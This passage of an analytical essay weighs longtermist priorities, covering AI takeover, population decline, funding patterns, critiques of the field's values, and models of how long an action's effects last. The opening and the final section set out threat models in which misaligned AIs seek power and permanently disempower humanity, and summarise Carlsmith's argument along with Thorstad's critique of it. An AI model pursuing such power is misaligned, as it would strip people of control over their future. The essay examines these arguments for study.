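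He also disputes that AI safety is mainly about preventing extinction. He thinks AIs that took control would probably leave some humans alive, because our whole civilisation uses only about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so even a slight wish to keep humans around would be enough. He also expects such AIs to spread to the stars. He therefore puts the chance that something before 2100 permanently prevents Earth-originating life from spreading to the stars at less than 1%, but the chance that something meaningfully changes the long-term value of our civilisation at more than 50%. Other readers objected that there are strong arguments for expecting extinction after a takeover, and that new technologies could make the world much easier to destroy.

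If MacAskill is right, civilisation would continue under either an AI takeover or a human dictatorship, and the danger in both cases is who would control it. A donor therefore can't use forecasts alone to decide which to fear more. She also has to judge which ruler would be worse. A human dictator might keep some ordinary human affections, but he might also be cruel in ways that an indifferent AI would not.

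Another reader, Ben Millwood, questioned whether extinction is special in the way Hutchinson supposes. Saving humanity this century has enormous long-term effects only if the risk later falls to almost nothing, since otherwise humanity will probably die out soon afterwards. People who expect the risk to fall often point to space settlement, because a single disaster couldn't reach every colony. But Millwood pointed out that the distance between colonies might also protect the ideas and institutions that settlers take with them, in which case a bad political order could last as long as the species.

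MacAskill also described a small survey from a summit on existential security in February 2026. He asked attendees which areas they would choose for a highly capable person who could work on anything. Combining their rankings gave this order:

1. AI-enabled concentration of human power
2. Misaligned, power-seeking AI
3. AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making, tied with governance after AGI
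5. Biological risks
6. The character of AIs
7. The welfare and rights of AIs
8. Acausal trade (a kind of cooperation between agents who can't communicate)
9. Space governance

Only 16 people replied, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to respond were probably not typical of the attendees. Respondents ranked areas by where one more person would be most useful, so the top area isn't necessarily the one they consider most dangerous. Six of the nine areas explicitly concern AI or its aftermath, and neither population decline nor cultural drift is on the list. The survey gives a little evidence that priorities within AI have changed, but it can't show how AI would compare with issues that nobody ranked.

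Some of the change in priorities may be only apparent. One reader suggested that people who work on extinction risk have stopped calling themselves longtermists because the label became a liability. If so, the people who still use the label would, as a group, seem to have different priorities than before, even if nobody had changed their mind.

### Preparing for many challenges at once

MacAskill had already argued for a broader set of priorities. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse reject the "all or nothing" view that everything depends on alignment. On that view, humanity either fails to align AI and permanently loses control, or succeeds and lets AI solve the remaining problems.

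MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. People and their institutions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" uses the term "grand challenges" for the most important problems that rapid AI progress could create. A development qualifies if the way people handle it changes the expected value of life from Earth by at least 0.1% of the difference between painless extinction now and the best possible civilisation. This is a much lower bar than for existential risks. A technology that might let a regime seize 1% of all resources forever could qualify, even if the other 99% were used well.

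Nanotechnology reappears among these challenges because AI might solve the problems that have held it up. Engineered pandemics and swarms of tiny drones reappear too. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that 10 billion armed drones the size of large beetles, more than one for every person on Earth, would fit inside one large aircraft hangar. Other challenges include concentrated power, digital minds and space governance. AI could quickly make space valuable, since solar farms capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output could supply over a billion times as much energy as humanity uses now.

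*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against leaving all the challenges other than AI takeover to an aligned superintelligence, because some will arrive before such a system exists and others have solutions that work only if people agree on them early. For example, countries may be willing to promise to share power while none of them knows who will win the race to build superintelligence, but the winner will have little reason to make such a promise afterwards. The paper still describes AI takeover as much more neglected than it should be, so it argues for doing more about the other challenges, not for ignoring takeover.

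The argument for preparing broadly is fairly strong if research effort has diminishing returns. But the bar for a grand challenge is low, so a donor can't use the list to decide which item to fund first. Most of the items also depend on the forecast that AI will greatly accelerate research. If it doesn't, nanotechnology and the settlement of space become remote again, so a donor who spreads her money across the whole list is still betting mainly on AI.

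MacAskill and Moorhouse do not include population decline among the ten kinds of challenge they discuss. This may be because they forecast that AI could transform the economy before low birth rates do most of their damage, which takes generations. A donor who thinks there is a 70% chance of that might count only 30% of the harm she would otherwise expect from population decline. To justify ignoring the problem, she would also need to believe that it is much smaller than the others or that her money would achieve little.

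Hanson draws a nearly opposite lesson from the same expectation of rapid change. In *AI is Acceleration*, he extends his argument about descendants to most of the concerns people have about AI. He sees these as concerns about the future, which AI may just bring sooner. He concludes that thinking about AI in particular is less useful than thinking about the future in general.

The main question is whether speed makes these problems worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which at ten times the pace would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days. They quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations and thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Hanson may be right that most of the problems would arise anyway, but a donor who can help slow AI down, or prepare institutions for it, has a reason to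 work on AI in particular, because this could give people more time to deal with all of them.

### Funders, founders and fashions

Money attracts people to a problem, as do evidence and values. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the funder directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, an increase of more than 50% on the previous year. If the 2025 total was only slightly above $1 billion, the $168 million was about a quarter of what it gave in 2024.

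AI dominates discussion of the far future, but effective altruists still donate more to global health. GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective ways to save and improve lives, committed $418 million in grants in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). By the middle of 2026 it had committed over $400 million more, and it expected the year's total to approach or exceed $1 billion.

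Hanson complained in 2022 that advocates of work on AI risk had far more resources available to them than sceptics did. This probably biases what people publish, because someone who thinks a problem is small is rarely paid to say so. But it doesn't explain why funders chose AI. Coefficient Giving says it did so because transformative AI may arrive soon and the world isn't ready for it. The same sense of urgency is also leading it to expand its work on biosecurity, one of the main issues competing with AI for attention.

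The founders' interests also influenced the field. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) recounts that Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, and that it only later turned to the dangers of AI built by others. His interest in AI therefore came before most of his fear of it. If the founders had been demographers, their followers might worry more about birth rates today. But the founders' interests can't be the whole explanation, since Bostrom, the other leading figure, ranked badly programmed superintelligence only fourth in 2002.

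Bill Gates and Elon Musk later praised Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and Burden and colleagues think the publicity may have contributed to the rapid growth in research and funding that followed. The book's influence is hard to separate from that of the technology, because neural networks had begun to improve quickly in 2012, two years before the book came out, and might have attracted the money anyway.

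Academic prestige is another possible influence. Hanson told AI Impacts that academics mainly choose topics to show how impressive they are, and that AI risk may suit them unusually well because it raises new conceptual problems. For example, a philosopher would impress more colleagues with a theorem about a machine that resists its off switch than with a proposal for cheaper housing for young families. Prestige might help explain what academics study, but it is a poor explanation of why engineers at AI companies are worried, since they don't need to publish theorems to keep their jobs.

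People also defer to each other, as Hutchinson suspects she does. If the 16 people at the summit had already discussed priorities with each other, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same answers from 16 strangers. Hanson suggested asking anyone who thinks AI risk is large how many of the people who agree with them do so for the same reasons. If most of those people rely on arguments that the person rejects, their agreement shouldn't reassure that person much.

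Technical progress probably explains more of AI's lead over nanotechnology than storytelling does, although chemists' hostility to nanotechnology complicates the comparison. Vivid stories surely help a cause spread, and the best-known one about AI is Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns the whole planet into a paperclip factory. But nanotechnology had grey goo, an equally vivid story with nearly the same plot, as well as Bostrom's support and a famous founder, Drexler. It lost attention when the machines failed to appear, while concern about AI grew as AI systems improved. Population decline is harder to explain, because falling birth rates have been visible in official statistics for decades. If measurable evidence were enough to attract longtermists' attention, the issue should have attracted much more.

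## Whether the field's values represent those of humanity

The small community that studies threats to humanity chose AI as its main concern without asking the rest of humanity. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that it shouldn't make such choices alone, because its founding ideas depend on moral views that few people share. Both belonged to this community when their preprint appeared in 2021. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, and Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

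### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call the field's founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism. Transhumanism is the view that it would be good to explore ways of living beyond the human ones we know, with much longer lives, greater intelligence or a greater capacity for pleasure.

Someone who accepts all three will think that a very advanced civilisation could contain an enormous amount of value, that failing to reach this future would be an existential catastrophe, and that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent that catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp are describing a simplified type and don't claim that every researcher in the field believes all of this.

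The outlook affects what counts as a catastrophe. In 2013 Bostrom included among existential risks a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. If people lived sustainably and fairly on Earth for the next billion years but made no major technological progress, they would never reach technological maturity. By Bostrom's definition that would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone next year.

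Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would consider these two outcomes morally equivalent. Bostrom's definition puts them in the same category but doesn't imply that they are equally bad. At 10 billion lives per century, the sustainable billion years would contain 10^17 lives, which a total utilitarian would greatly prefer to none. She would still think that both outcomes lose almost everything, because 10^17 is a negligible fraction of the 10^45 lives that Greaves and MacAskill think possible if digital minds settle the galaxy. The criticism does succeed against Bostrom's maxipok rule, which gives no reason to prefer the billion years to the war.

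Toby Ord later defined an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition that doesn't mention technology. He proposes that we make ourselves safe first and then decide together, in a "Long Reflection", what our potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that we can't identify threats to our potential before we know what it is. The objection is a good one where people disagree about which futures are bad. Ord, for example, considers a society that renounces all further technological progress a possible dystopia, but others might be happy to live in it. The objection has little force in the case of extinction, which Cremer and Kemp agree most people want to avoid.

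### How unusual these values are

Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their outcomes. Total utilitarians are only part of that group. They also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties.

These figures don't measure what most people believe. Philosophers are so divided about ethics that a theory with 23.6% support may be about as popular as its rivals. The 2007 survey covered members of a transhumanist association, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many other people would accept transhumanist ideas.

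Probably few people hold all three views. If a fifth of the population held each one and the views were independent, only 1 person in 125 would hold all three. The real share would be higher if people who hold one view tend to hold the others, but it could not exceed the share who hold the least popular view.

People who reject this combination may still partly agree with the field. The surveys by Schubert and colleagues and by Coleman and colleagues suggest that ordinary people share much of the field's horror of extinction, at least when they expect a good future, but not its priorities.

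### When it matters that a group is unrepresentative

A rare moral view can be correct, as abolitionism was when only a tiny minority wanted to end slavery everywhere. This point answers critics who reject longtermism because it is unpopular, but it doesn't answer Cremer and Kemp, who say that representativeness has no bearing on whether the three views are true. They argue that nobody knows which moral theory is right, so it is risky to rely on a single uncommon one when its mistakes could harm everyone.

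A better reply is that groups with different values can usefully specialise. Suppose one donor cares most about extinction, another cares most about poverty, and each has $1 million. Each cause gets $1 million whether both donors split their money equally or each gives only to her favourite cause, but in the second case the person choosing the projects is the one who cares most about the results. On this view, longtermists dominating research on extinction is no more troubling than animal lovers running most animal charities.

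This reply succeeds for research and private giving, but not for policies that everyone has to obey. Monitoring the whole population, for example, would affect people who reject the values behind it. Defenders answer that democratic governments consult many groups before adopting such a policy, so a small field can't impose its views. That is usually true, but specialists can strongly influence a subject that few other people follow. Cremer and Kemp note that existential risk already appears in a report by the UN Secretary-General and that a think tank passes the field's advice to the British government.

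Outsiders can also misread the field's numbers. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists keep reporting Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of human extinction. An official who makes the same mistake may approve drastic measures to save lives, even though the estimate also covers futures in which people survive.

Specialisation also works badly if researchers are afraid to disagree. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, Cremer reported that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper because they feared offending funders. MacAskill and several others involved in grant decisions replied that they welcomed such criticism, and MacAskill offered to help fund more of it. Their replies are reassuring about how they would treat critics, but a junior researcher who has heard her seniors' warnings may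 still keep quiet.

### Whether the approach licenses dangerous measures

Cremer and Kemp worry most about "response risk", the harm that people do while trying to prevent a disaster. Governments often use a threat to justify emergency powers and then keep them. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The threat of sudden nuclear war led the country to give the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster.

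They expect governments to claim even greater powers if the threat is extinction, and fear that Bostrom has given governments an argument for doing so. In a 2019 paper he considered inventions that would destroy civilisation by default. One solution he described was to make everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Officials would monitor the tags and could send police or drones to stop a suspect.

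Bostrom recommends such a system only if inventions of this kind exist. Cremer and Kemp fear that an aspiring autocrat would use his argument and ignore that condition. They compare this to Stalin's use of Marx, who never meant communism to justify a brutal dictatorship. They don't accuse most longtermists of wanting a police state.

The historical examples show that fear of catastrophe can be dangerous when governments act on it, but not that the techno-utopian approach is especially dangerous. Longtermism had nothing to do with the Patriot Act or presidential control of nuclear weapons, and a government that cared only about its living citizens might demand the same surveillance to prevent an engineered plague.

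A better reason to worry about this approach in particular is that its stakes have almost no upper limit. Bostrom calculated that if there is a 1% chance of 10^54 future people, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than saving a billion lives. A total utilitarian might therefore sacrifice more living people than she expected to save among the living, which someone who counts only the living would never do. Greaves and MacAskill avoid this conclusion by limiting the duty they defend to cases where acting on it requires no serious wrong. Longtermists who accept that limit have a good answer to the charge, but those who simply maximise expected value do not.

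Cremer and Kemp also complain that the field rarely considers leaving dangerous technologies unbuilt. They point out that a 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification seems to have curtailed research on it, and that Ord recommended researching aligned AI instead of delaying AI. This criticism was fairer in 2021 than it is in 2026, now that Anthropic's chief executive has called for slower development.

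### Whether longtermists rank potential above living people

In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), the philosopher Émile Torres accuses longtermists of caring more about humanity's "potential" than about people who exist. Torres illustrates this with a choice between two buttons. One saves a million living people. The other lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, when 10^14 people will live in the future if humanity survives. The second button also saves a million lives in expectation (10^14 × 10^−8), so Torres says that Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin.

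This is a fair account of what the total view implies, and many people will find it a good reason to reject that view. But Greaves and MacAskill's case for working on AI doesn't depend on the total view. "Potential" is also less abstract than Torres suggests, since longtermists mostly want to protect the lives of future people.

Torres also quotes Bostrom misleadingly. In Torres's Current Affairs essay, Bostrom seems to say that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three, and four", but his sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", and he isn't one. Torres also quotes his description of a collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but leaves out the next sentence, in which Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps regard both a collapse and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad. The missing words refute the claim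 that Bostrom is indifferent to massacres, but standard utilitarians still have to accept the ranking that Torres finds appalling.

Another of Torres's examples comes from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead thought it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more. He later added a note denying that their lives are intrinsically more valuable. In practice, the costs of saving lives differ greatly. If saving a life costs $4,000 in a poor country and $4 million in a rich one, the life in the rich country would have to matter a thousand times as much to the future to justify the expense. Beckstead's argument therefore gives donors little reason to abandon the poor, but it does value people partly by their usefulness to later generations,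 and critics are entitled to object to that.

### Whether longtermism leaves institutions unexamined

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) argues that longtermists' approach to ethics leads them to leave existing political and economic institutions unexamined. They try to measure well-being from a detached standpoint. In her view nobody can recognise an injustice that way, because it takes knowledge of history to see how one group came to have power over another. She argues that longtermism therefore appeals to billionaires, because it lets them see themselves as saviours without asking how they got rich.

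Crary's main example is climate change. She says that Ord and MacAskill consider clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements to cut emissions, but not major changes to the economy. MacAskill does write that solving the problem requires companies like Shell to go out of business, but Crary calls this empty rhetoric because his recommendation is to donate to effective charities.

Some effective altruists reply that they can in principle evaluate social movements and use the methods of historians and sociologists. Crary answers that their detached standpoint makes this impossible. The effective altruists have the better argument. A person can study how a government took land from its owners, conclude that their descendants deserve it back, and then ask which campaign is most likely to return it, without discarding what she learned from the history.

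Crary's criticism is stronger as a description of what longtermists have done. The benefits of a vaccine are easier to quantify than those of a protest movement, and a rich donor has obvious reasons to prefer the vaccine. Longtermists have since paid more attention to the concentration of power through AI, but this only partly answers her criticism, because people who fear that a future dictator will seize AI may still say nothing about who owns it today.

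### Ideas with eugenic ancestors

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have criticised the field's history. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, expands it on its page *TESCREAL* as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue in a paper introduced by DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* that these ideologies drive the effort to build AGI and that their roots lie in the Anglo-American eugenics movement. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, a eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957.

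Rejecting these ideologies only because of their origins would be a genetic fallacy, but their origins can still be a reason to check whether the old attitudes survive. Bostrom's 2002 list of risks, for example, included "dysgenic pressures", the fear that a population's inherited abilities will decline, although he gave reasons to doubt that this would become a serious problem. A critic can challenge that fear with evidence about genetics and education, without referring to Huxley.

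The history also can't explain why people fear AI. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces both AI's boosters and its "doomers" to the same ideologies. If so, the ideologies may explain why both groups think AGI is so important, but not why one welcomes it and the other expects it to kill everyone. Globaia, a Canadian group that summarised the paper, adds that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of these views, and that many people who work on AI don't know about the connection.

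Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on the historical link to eugenics. According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), a summary of their paper, they object to building a system whose uses nobody has defined. Engineers can test a bridge or a medical scanner against the job it is meant to do, but nobody can list all the jobs an AGI is meant to do. This is a serious objection, and many people who fear AI for longtermist reasons would agree with it.

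### Whose world is ending

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, ask whose world people mean when they warn that "the world" may end. They argue that popular writing about extinction and global catastrophe aims to secure white people's futures and presents this aim as a concern for everybody. They turn instead to visions of the future by Black, Indigenous and other writers of colour.

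The chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, from the book *Calamity Theory*, makes a similar criticism. It notes that Bostrom classed genocide as a "local" risk in 2002 because it destroys one people and not humanity. It also quotes the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others dread from climate change, such as ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and the disintegration of their cultures.

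Bostrom complained in 2013 that a research database contained about 900 papers on dung beetles but fewer than 50 on human extinction. A similar search for the chapter in March 2020 found 100 papers on human extinction, 2,103 on dung beetles and 7,166 on genocide. Scholars had written a great deal about the destruction of peoples, but not under the term "human extinction".

The claim about motives is the weakest part of this criticism. Extinction would kill people of every race, so anyone has reason to fear it, and a self-interested motive would not make the danger less real. Defenders of the definition are also right that calling one crime murder and another genocide doesn't excuse the murder. But the critics are right to object to the maxipok rule, which does more than name a category, and under which the destruction of a people counts only if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely.

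Peoples who have survived catastrophes may also have knowledge the field needs. The priority of a disaster that kills billions depends heavily on whether the survivors could rebuild, and researchers have little evidence about that. The history of communities that lost most of their members, land and institutions is some of the best evidence available, though it is imperfect because those communities lived beside societies that hadn't collapsed.

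Less powerful people also talk about the end of the world. *Apocalypse from Below*, an article in political theory, groups Mitchell and Chaudhury with critics who believe apocalyptic thinking encourages authoritarian and discriminatory policies, but notes that other theorists have recently defended such thinking.

### What democratic choice would change

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the likelihood of catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethical questions of how bad extinction would be and what kinds of society are good. They also want researchers to state their assumptions openly and to borrow methods from disaster research, which considers people's vulnerability and exposure as well as the hazards themselves. They want the field to recruit people with other values and to submit its policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

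Separating the questions is the most useful of these proposals and probably the easiest to carry out. A total utilitarian and someone who counts only the living could then use the same estimate of the chance of extinction and apply their own values to it. The estimate wouldn't determine which risk either of them should study first, because that depends on what they want to protect.

Cremer and Kemp expect democratic groups to make better and fairer judgements. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used mathematics and computer models to show that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a more uniform group whose members are individually better. Diversity might therefore help a panel estimate whether a virus could kill everyone, which is a question with a right answer, but Hong and Page's work can't show that a majority is right about whether the world loses anything when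 a happy person is never born.

Citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended changes across the economy and laws against ecocide, the mass destruction of ecosystems. Cremer and Kemp add that citizens often become more concerned about a subject as they deliberate. AI would be a harder subject for an assembly because experts disagree about it so much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, weeks of argument barely reduced the disagreement. Whoever chose the expert witnesses could therefore strongly influence the result.

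Assemblies with the priorities that Coleman and colleagues found would probably move money from preventing extinction to healthcare and reducing poverty. Several days of discussion might change those priorities, although a short lesson did not. Assemblies might also demand stricter limits on AI. Cremer and Kemp argue that the public is often more cautious than its government, but acknowledge that many people think the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Caution also has drawbacks, since a town that refuses a nuclear plant may go on burning coal.

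Random selection would also leave out some unusual views. If 1% of the population holds a view, an assembly of 100 people has about a 37% chance of including nobody who holds it. People who believe that future generations matter enormously would see this as a serious defect, because future people can't speak for themselves at the assembly.

### Who would speak for future people

One reader of Cremer's post objected that the paper never mentions how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. People alive today are a minority of those their decisions will affect, so a vote among them can be unrepresentative too. A longtermist could fairly say that she is trying to protect the largest group that has no vote.

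Someone who represents future people doesn't know what they will want. If an assembly reserved ten seats for citizens to argue on behalf of people living in 2200, one might say that future people will want to settle other planets, and another that they will want the forests left alone. Nobody from 2200 can correct either representative, so each may be describing her own ideals.

People who represent future generations can speak with more confidence about needs that almost any human would have. People in 2200 will want food, clean air and protection from violence, and they will probably want to be able to change laws they dislike. Their representatives could therefore reasonably oppose a permanent dictatorship or an invention likely to kill everyone. The representatives would have much less authority to say whether there should be 1 billion people or 100 billion, or whether humans should become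 posthuman.

Giving future people votes in proportion to their numbers would bring back the original dispute. If 10^16 people will live in the future, the 8 billion alive now would have less than one vote in a million, and the interests of the far future would decide almost everything. If only living people vote, those interests count only as far as living people care about them. The number of future voters also depends on the decision itself, since a choice that leads to extinction would leave none. Only people alive now could settle how much future people count, and they would have to do so before an assembly voted on anything else.

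## Whether thin evidence leaves the choice to prior beliefs and values

Even people who agree on how much future generations count must predict how their choices will affect those generations. Nobody has observed a policy's effects over ten thousand years, and some critics of longtermism argue that evidence this thin can't rank the risks. If they are right, the ranking probably comes from the beliefs and values people already had.

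When evidence is thin, people's priorities can depend on prior beliefs that aren't moral values. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the worried participants and the sceptics differed mainly in how fast they expected the world to change and how far they trusted long theoretical arguments. A person can hold either view regardless of how much she values future lives. But if no evidence can correct her view, it will influence her priorities as strongly as a value would.

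### How quickly the effects of an action fade

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (2025) that we can't justifiably expect anything we do now to have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years ahead. One of his reasons is that the chance of an action still making a difference shrinks as time passes. If an action has an even chance of ceasing to make a difference in each century, the chance that it still makes one after a billion years is below 1 in 10^1,000,000.

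He also considers a more optimistic case, in which humanity, if it survives the next 10,000 years, has a 1% chance of nearly eliminating existential risk and locking in good values. The risk of losing that good state is then only 1% per million years. Even so, the state has only a 0.004% chance of lasting a billion years.

This counts against plans for the year one billion, but longtermists don't need to look that far ahead. At a risk of 1% per million years, the good state would last about 100 million years on average. A 1% chance of reaching it is therefore worth an expected million years, or 10^14 lives at 10 billion per century. That matches Greaves and MacAskill's "restricted" estimate of the future population, under which AI safety still did much better than bednets. So Schwitzgebel's more generous assumptions remove the most distant part of the future but leave enough to support longtermism.

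Schwitzgebel also argues that if the universe lasts for ever, every action may have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones, and their sum is undefined. Even a 0.1% credence in such a universe makes the expected value of every action undefined. But this is as much a problem for a gift of bednets as for a gift to AI safety, unless donors ignore very distant effects, as he recommends.

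*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) models how an action's effect on the future can fade. Suppose an action saves humanity from extinction. Each later year has some chance, *r*, of an event that cancels the difference, such as another disaster that kills everyone anyway. The chance that the action still matters after *t* years is about *e*^(−*rt*). If every year of survival is equally valuable, the action's expected value is proportional to 1/*r*, so a tenfold fall in *r* makes it ten times as valuable.

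The result changes if humanity settles other stars. The settled region would expand in all directions, so its volume would grow roughly as *t*³. Ignoring the delay before settlement starts, the total of *t*³ × *e*^(−*rt*) over all future time is 6/*r*⁴, so a tenfold fall in *r* makes the action 10,000 times as valuable.

Tarsney chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, these include a constant *r* and cautious figures for the speed of interstellar travel and the number of future lives. He concludes that longtermism does well if we simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the facts, it wins only because of minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Nobody has data on *r* for a civilisation spread across many stars, so a donor who relies on this model has to guess its value, and small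 differences between guesses matter a great deal.

### Effects that nobody can weigh

An action might have large, lasting effects that no one can judge to be good or bad. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes simple cases of this problem from complex ones. Catching a later bus is a simple case. It may change which strangers meet and therefore who is born, and one of their descendants could be a tyrant. But you have no more reason to expect a tyrant from the later bus than from the earlier one, so Greaves thinks you can reasonably treat the possibilities as cancelling out.

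In complex cases there are real reasons on both sides. A grant for AI safety research might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make AI products more reliable, attract investment and speed up the race to build dangerous systems. These reasons don't simply cancel out, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves thinks this problem is especially pressing for effective altruists. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

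Suppose a donor can say only that a grant changes the chance of extinction by between −1 and +1 in a billion. With 10^16 future lives at stake, the expected effect could be anywhere from 10 million lives lost to 10 million saved. If she decides that the grant saves lives, she may be relying on her trust in researchers or her dislike of doing nothing.

Schwitzgebel tries to show how easily people can invent arguments of this kind. Suppose a nuclear war now would have a 5% chance of destroying humanity but would frighten the survivors into enough caution to lower the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century for the next 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of surviving those years would rise from 13.3% to 14.0%. He isn't recommending a nuclear war. He thinks we have no good way to check such stories, and suspects people believe the ones that please them or excite their imagination.

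We can partly check this story, though. The war improves humanity's chances only if the fear lasts more than 5,000 years, and Schwitzgebel's own argument that effects fade is a strong reason to doubt that it would. Some stories about the far future are less plausible than others, so we aren't completely clueless. But this kind of check is much better at ruling out an implausible story than at choosing between two plausible ones, such as the two about the grant.

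Schwitzgebel's practical advice is close to that of many longtermists. He thinks AI risk and climate change deserve attention for their possible effects on our grandchildren and, much more speculatively, on people six hundred years from now. *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), a reply to an earlier post of his, quotes him as accepting much of Ord's practical advice and objecting only to using events a million years away to justify it.

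### What one safe century is worth

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts total utilitarianism and expected value for the sake of argument. He then argues that people who think existential risk is high should value reducing it less than they do.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, assumes that every century is worth the same amount, *v*, and that each brings the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, and adding up the value of all those centuries gives

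*value of the future = v(1 − r)/r*

If the risk of extinction is a constant 10% per century, humanity can expect to survive nine complete centuries. Suppose we remove this century's risk but can't change any later risk. We are then sure to survive this century and can expect nine more, a gain of one century.

Removing all of this century's risk adds one century to the expected future, however high the risk is. At 20% per century, it raises the expected number of complete centuries from four to five. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. If we can remove only one percentage point of risk, the gain is a tenth of a century when the risk is 10% and a twentieth when it is 20%, so the same cut is less valuable on a pessimist's estimate.

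This changes the earlier ranking of three actions. On the total view, Action A, which lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, was worth 10^10 lives, half a million times as much as Action B, which prevents a recoverable disaster. If later centuries each carry a 10% risk, extinction means losing about ten centuries on average, or 10^11 lives, and A is worth only about 100,000. That is only five times B's 20,000, so a modest correction to the forecasts could reverse the order.

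Thorstad considers several ways to defend the larger figures, but none of the following produces an astronomical gain. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as this one, removing this century's 10% risk is worth ten present centuries. If value grows with the square of the century's number, removing that risk is worth 190. Halving the risk in this and every future century is worth ten.

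He thinks the best reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis that risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. The table applies his formula to a risk of 10% per century that later falls to 1 in 10,000.

| How long the 10% risk lasts | Gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|
| For ever | 1 century |
| 50 centuries | about 7 centuries |
| 10 centuries | about 390 centuries |
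| This century only | 1,000 centuries |

The hypothesis restores the case for reducing risk now, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad thinks it lacks good support. A longtermist can reply that she doesn't need to be confident in the hypothesis. If she gives a 1% chance to the last row and a 99% chance to the first, the gain is about 11 centuries, and almost all of it comes from the 1%. As with Tarsney's result, the decision then depends on a small probability that she can't check.

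Even a dictatorship that locked in its rule would last only about ten centuries on average if each century carried a 10% risk of extinction. But some forms of lock-in could lower that risk, since a world government with superintelligent AI might prevent wars and engineered plagues. This is a reason to treat AI differently from asteroids or pandemics, because how people handle AI could determine how dangerous later centuries are. Schwitzgebel doubts that such a government would be safe, since one too rigid to change its values might also be too rigid to handle an unexpected threat.

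### Thorstad's critique of the argument from power-seeking

Thorstad's arguments about later risk concern how much we gain by preventing a catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, published in June, Thorstad (2026) considers whether AI is likely to cause one. He examines Carlsmith's version of the argument for AI catastrophe. Carlsmith argues that companies will have strong incentives to build powerful AIs that pursue goals, and that aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look useful. He also argues that some misaligned AIs will seek power over humans until humanity has permanently lost control.

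The argument relies on instrumental convergence. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together under that name:

- *Goal Realization*: power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue so much of it that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

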